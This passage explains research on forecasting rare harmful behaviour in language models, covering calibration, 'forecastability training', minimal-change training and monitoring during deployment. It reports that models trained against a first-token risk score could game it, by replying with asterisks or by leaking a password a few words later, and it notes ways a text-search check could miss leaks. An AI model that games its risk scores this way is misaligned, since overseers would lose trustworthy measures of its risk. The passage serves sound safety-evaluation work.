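A developer who has made earlier forecasts and measured the outcomes can calibrate new forecasts with a fitted correction of the form α × forecast + β, which removes the part of the error that recurs from one forecast to the next. Schwarzer and Niekum fitted α and β on 33 passwords and applied them to seven others. The squared error fell by a factor of less than six in the password game and about six in the gridworld. On toxic WildChat prompts, it fell by a factor of 1.4 to 4.3, depending on the Qwen3 model and the random seed.

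Calibration can also produce a forecast that doesn't depend on the test results. In the stricter password game, some prompt could usually get the model to leak the password. For most models in that game, the best correction had a slope α close to zero and predicted a leak probability near 1 for every password. That prediction would have been wrong by about 14 orders of magnitude for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose passwords had withstood the optimised attacks. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore recommend checking the fitted slope as well as the error.

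Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals, but the known noise on a straight tail lets us estimate roughly how wide they would be. In the worked example q′ is 0.5, so even the most precise unbiased forecast has a standard deviation of about 1.4 in ψ. An interval of one standard deviation either side of the corrected forecast of 0.19 runs from about 0.001 to 0.67. Reporting this interval would at least help keep developers from treating 0.19 as a measurement.

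Such an interval accounts only for random variation in which queries the two sets contain. In the earlier cipher example, two standard deviations above the forecast of 0.006 was only about 0.08, but the riskiest deployment query had p = 0.9.

### Training the model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum's main proposal, forecastability training, keeps the forecasting method unchanged and fine-tunes the model until the method works on it.

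1. Collect many large sets of queries, such as the prompts for each password in the password game.
2. Split each set at random into a small fit set, which stands in for the evaluation set, and a large deployment set.
3. Fit the line to the ten highest fit scores and compare its forecasts with the highest deployment scores. The training loss is a weighted sum of the squared errors, in which each tenfold increase in deployment size counts equally.
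4. Work out how each score would have to move to reduce the loss, and discard every change that would raise a score.
5. Add a penalty for moving the model's next-token probabilities away from the original model's, update the model slightly, and start again with a new random split.

The password game took 200 such updates. To save computing, the researchers rescored a full set only every five updates and rescored just its 296 riskiest prompts after the other updates.

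Using a new split at each update matters because a model can overfit to a fixed one. When the researchers kept the split fixed, training raised the scores of the specific prompts in the fit set without changing those of the deployment prompts, and the improvement did not carry over to new passwords.

The rule in step 4, called an improving-only mask, stops training from reducing the forecast error by making the model worse. A forecast that is too low can become accurate either because the deployment scores fall or because the fit scores rise. In an early version without the mask, the squared error on new passwords fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The mask does not guarantee safety for every prompt, since all the scores depend on the same parameters and an update that lowers one can raise another.

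### What the training achieved

The table shows the factor by which each method reduced the squared forecast error on passwords or layouts the model had not trained on. Direct safety training means fine-tuning the model to lower its risk scores without regard to the forecast. In the gridworld, the equivalent is training the agent to maximise its return.

| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
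| Calibration alone | under 6 | 6 |
| Direct safety training | under 6 | 15 |
| Direct safety training, then calibration | under 6 | 26 |
| Forecastability training | 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability training, then calibration | 75 | 52 |

The factor of 60 is an average over ten runs, and the median is 46. Put another way, the typical error in the password game fell from a factor of 57 to about 1.8.

That accuracy has less practical value than it seems to, because forecastability training also lowered the highest leak probability on new passwords to about 10^−41, and a developer would treat a forecast of 10^−30 the same way. Direct safety training lowered the risk about as far, but afterwards the models answered at most 9 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, compared with 14 to 16 after forecastability training.

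In the gridworld, forecastability training gave no better forecasts than return maximisation until the researchers added calibration. It did produce a somewhat better agent, raising the average return by 27%, compared with 18% for return maximisation, and reducing the worst shortfall on new layouts by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6. These results used exact scores for each layout. When the researchers instead estimated the scores from 16 sampled episodes per layout, the forecast error still fell by a factor of 30, compared with 10 for return maximisation. With one episode per layout, it fell by a factor of 6.5, but the agent's average return dropped from 0.76 to 0.16.

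These results all depend on what the training sets contained. The password sets included optimised attacks and the gridworld sets included layouts full of traps, so the model learned to behave predictably on the rare kinds of query that later appeared in the held-out sets. Schwarzer and Niekum did not test any kind of query that was missing from training. Training also needs scores for sets as large as a deployment, and a developer who has those scores already knows the worst case in those sets. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore expect the method to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small tests, for example for new sets of tasks that arrive during deployment.

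### Changing the model as little as possible

Some developers want a better forecast for the model they already have, especially if a large change would invalidate other safety tests they have run on it. Schwarzer and Niekum's second version, minimal-change training, replaces the mask with a penalty on any rise in a score above its original value. A score that has fallen below that value may rise back towards it.

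Every term of the error scales with q′, so training can reduce the error by moving the top scores closer together, whatever shape the tail has. To prevent this, they added a further constraint that keeps the spread of the top scores close to that of a straightened copy of the original tail.

The experiments suggest that the shortcut accounts for much of the gain from the mask. On the stricter password game, 200 updates with the mask alone cut the squared error 185-fold, but after the researchers rescaled the trained scores to the reference spread, the error was about five times larger than before training. They treat the rescaling as a diagnostic, since there are other ways to discount the squeezing, and they count the gain from squeezing as real. Still, the result shows that a large improvement factor doesn't necessarily mean a straighter tail.

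With both constraints, the squared error fell 4.4-fold in the stricter password game and 3.2-fold on toxic WildChat prompts, and most of the gain remained after the rescaling. A 4.4-fold drop roughly halves the typical error, so a forecast that was off by a factor of 100 would be off by a factor of about 10. Forecasts improved for every held-out password and for 33 of 40 held-out sets of WildChat prompts. The highest leak probability fell by 2.6 orders of magnitude on average, and the models still answered ordinary prompts normally. For one held-out password, 33 of the 935 prompts became riskier, the worst by a factor of about 150, though all stayed below the new maximum.

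### When the score stops measuring the risk

In their first attempts on real prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum trained Qwen3 models with up to eight billion parameters on toxic WildChat prompts, using the mask. The squared forecast error fell by factors of 4 to 203, but trained models of three sizes gave no usable reply to any of 16 ordinary prompts, and most of the replies consisted of asterisks.

The models broke because the researchers measured the risk score and applied the penalty for changing the model at different points. The risk score came from the first token of a reply with the model's reasoning switched off. The penalty applied to the first token with reasoning switched on, where the model almost always opens its reasoning. Training could therefore distort the start of every reply with almost no penalty, and opening with asterisks kept the model from opening with an offensive word.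 Direct safety training with the same penalty broke the models in the same way. The researchers do not count these runs as evidence that the method works on natural prompts, and rely instead on the minimal-change runs, which applied the penalty at the start of the reply.

This is an extreme case of a general objection that Schwarzer and Niekum raise themselves. A risk score is useful because it tracks something the developer cares about, but it can stop tracking that when a model is trained against it. In the password game, a model could lower its score by leaking the password a few words later.

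To test for this, they also ran the longer-reply check described earlier on trained versions of the four-billion-parameter model, searching the whole text of each reply for the password. The original model had leaked it in about 5% of replies. Neither the version trained for forecastability nor the one trained directly for safety leaked it.

The check rules out the most obvious way of cheating, within limits. By the rule of three, zero leaks in 8,064 replies is consistent with a leak rate of up to about one in 2,700 on the prompts tested. A third of those prompts were the riskiest for the original model, but the trained model's riskiest prompts may be different. A text search would miss a password that the model translated or spelled out letter by letter.

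The researchers also refitted the trained models' scores with five forecasting methods not used in training, including a generalized Pareto fit. In the stricter game, the squared errors were 153 to 632 times smaller than before training, so the model had not merely adapted to one forecasting method. But this check uses the same first-token score, so it cannot show whether the score still tracks leaks.

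### Forecasting while the model is in use

If a developer refits the line after release, as Jones and colleagues suggest, they can track how close the model is to the unwanted behaviour by monitoring the highest elicitation probability among the queries so far. The line then forecasts how much longer the deployment can run at low risk. In the worked example, it reaches p = 0.5 at one query in 177,000. If the developer sets the limit there and relevant queries arrive at 5,000 a day, the deployment can run for about 35 days.

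After four days the developer has 20,000 scored queries, so the line has to extend only ninefold to reach 177,000, instead of 177-fold from the original 1,000. If the tail is straight, this cuts the average bias of the uncorrected method from 1.7q′ to about 0.75q′. If the developer retrains the model, the old scores no longer apply, but the developer can rescore the saved queries with the new model and fit a new line.

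Measuring p by sampling 100 answers to every live query would take about a hundred times as much computing, so a developer would probably score only a fraction of the traffic. The forecast would then have to extrapolate from that fraction to all the traffic. This monitoring also gives a warning only if risk climbs gradually. If the first cipher query to arrive has p = 0.9, its sender will probably get a harmful answer before anyone has scored the query.

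OpenAI makes a simpler kind of forecast before a release, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It takes recent conversations, removes the older model's answer and has the candidate model write a new one. It then searches these answers for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimates how often each kind will occur. After release, it takes the same measurements on real traffic and compares them with the forecast.

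These are forecasts of average rates, and Eshra and colleagues point out that the approach is less precise for rarer behaviours. If a model misbehaves once in ten million answers, a million replayed conversations have only about a 10% chance of containing an example. A developer could extend the approach to rarer behaviour by sampling several answers to each replayed conversation and fitting the line to the highest elicitation probabilities. The queries would come from the product's own users, so they would fit the Gumbel-tail method's assumptions better than benchmark queries do. Measurements after release would provide the outcomes needed for calibration.
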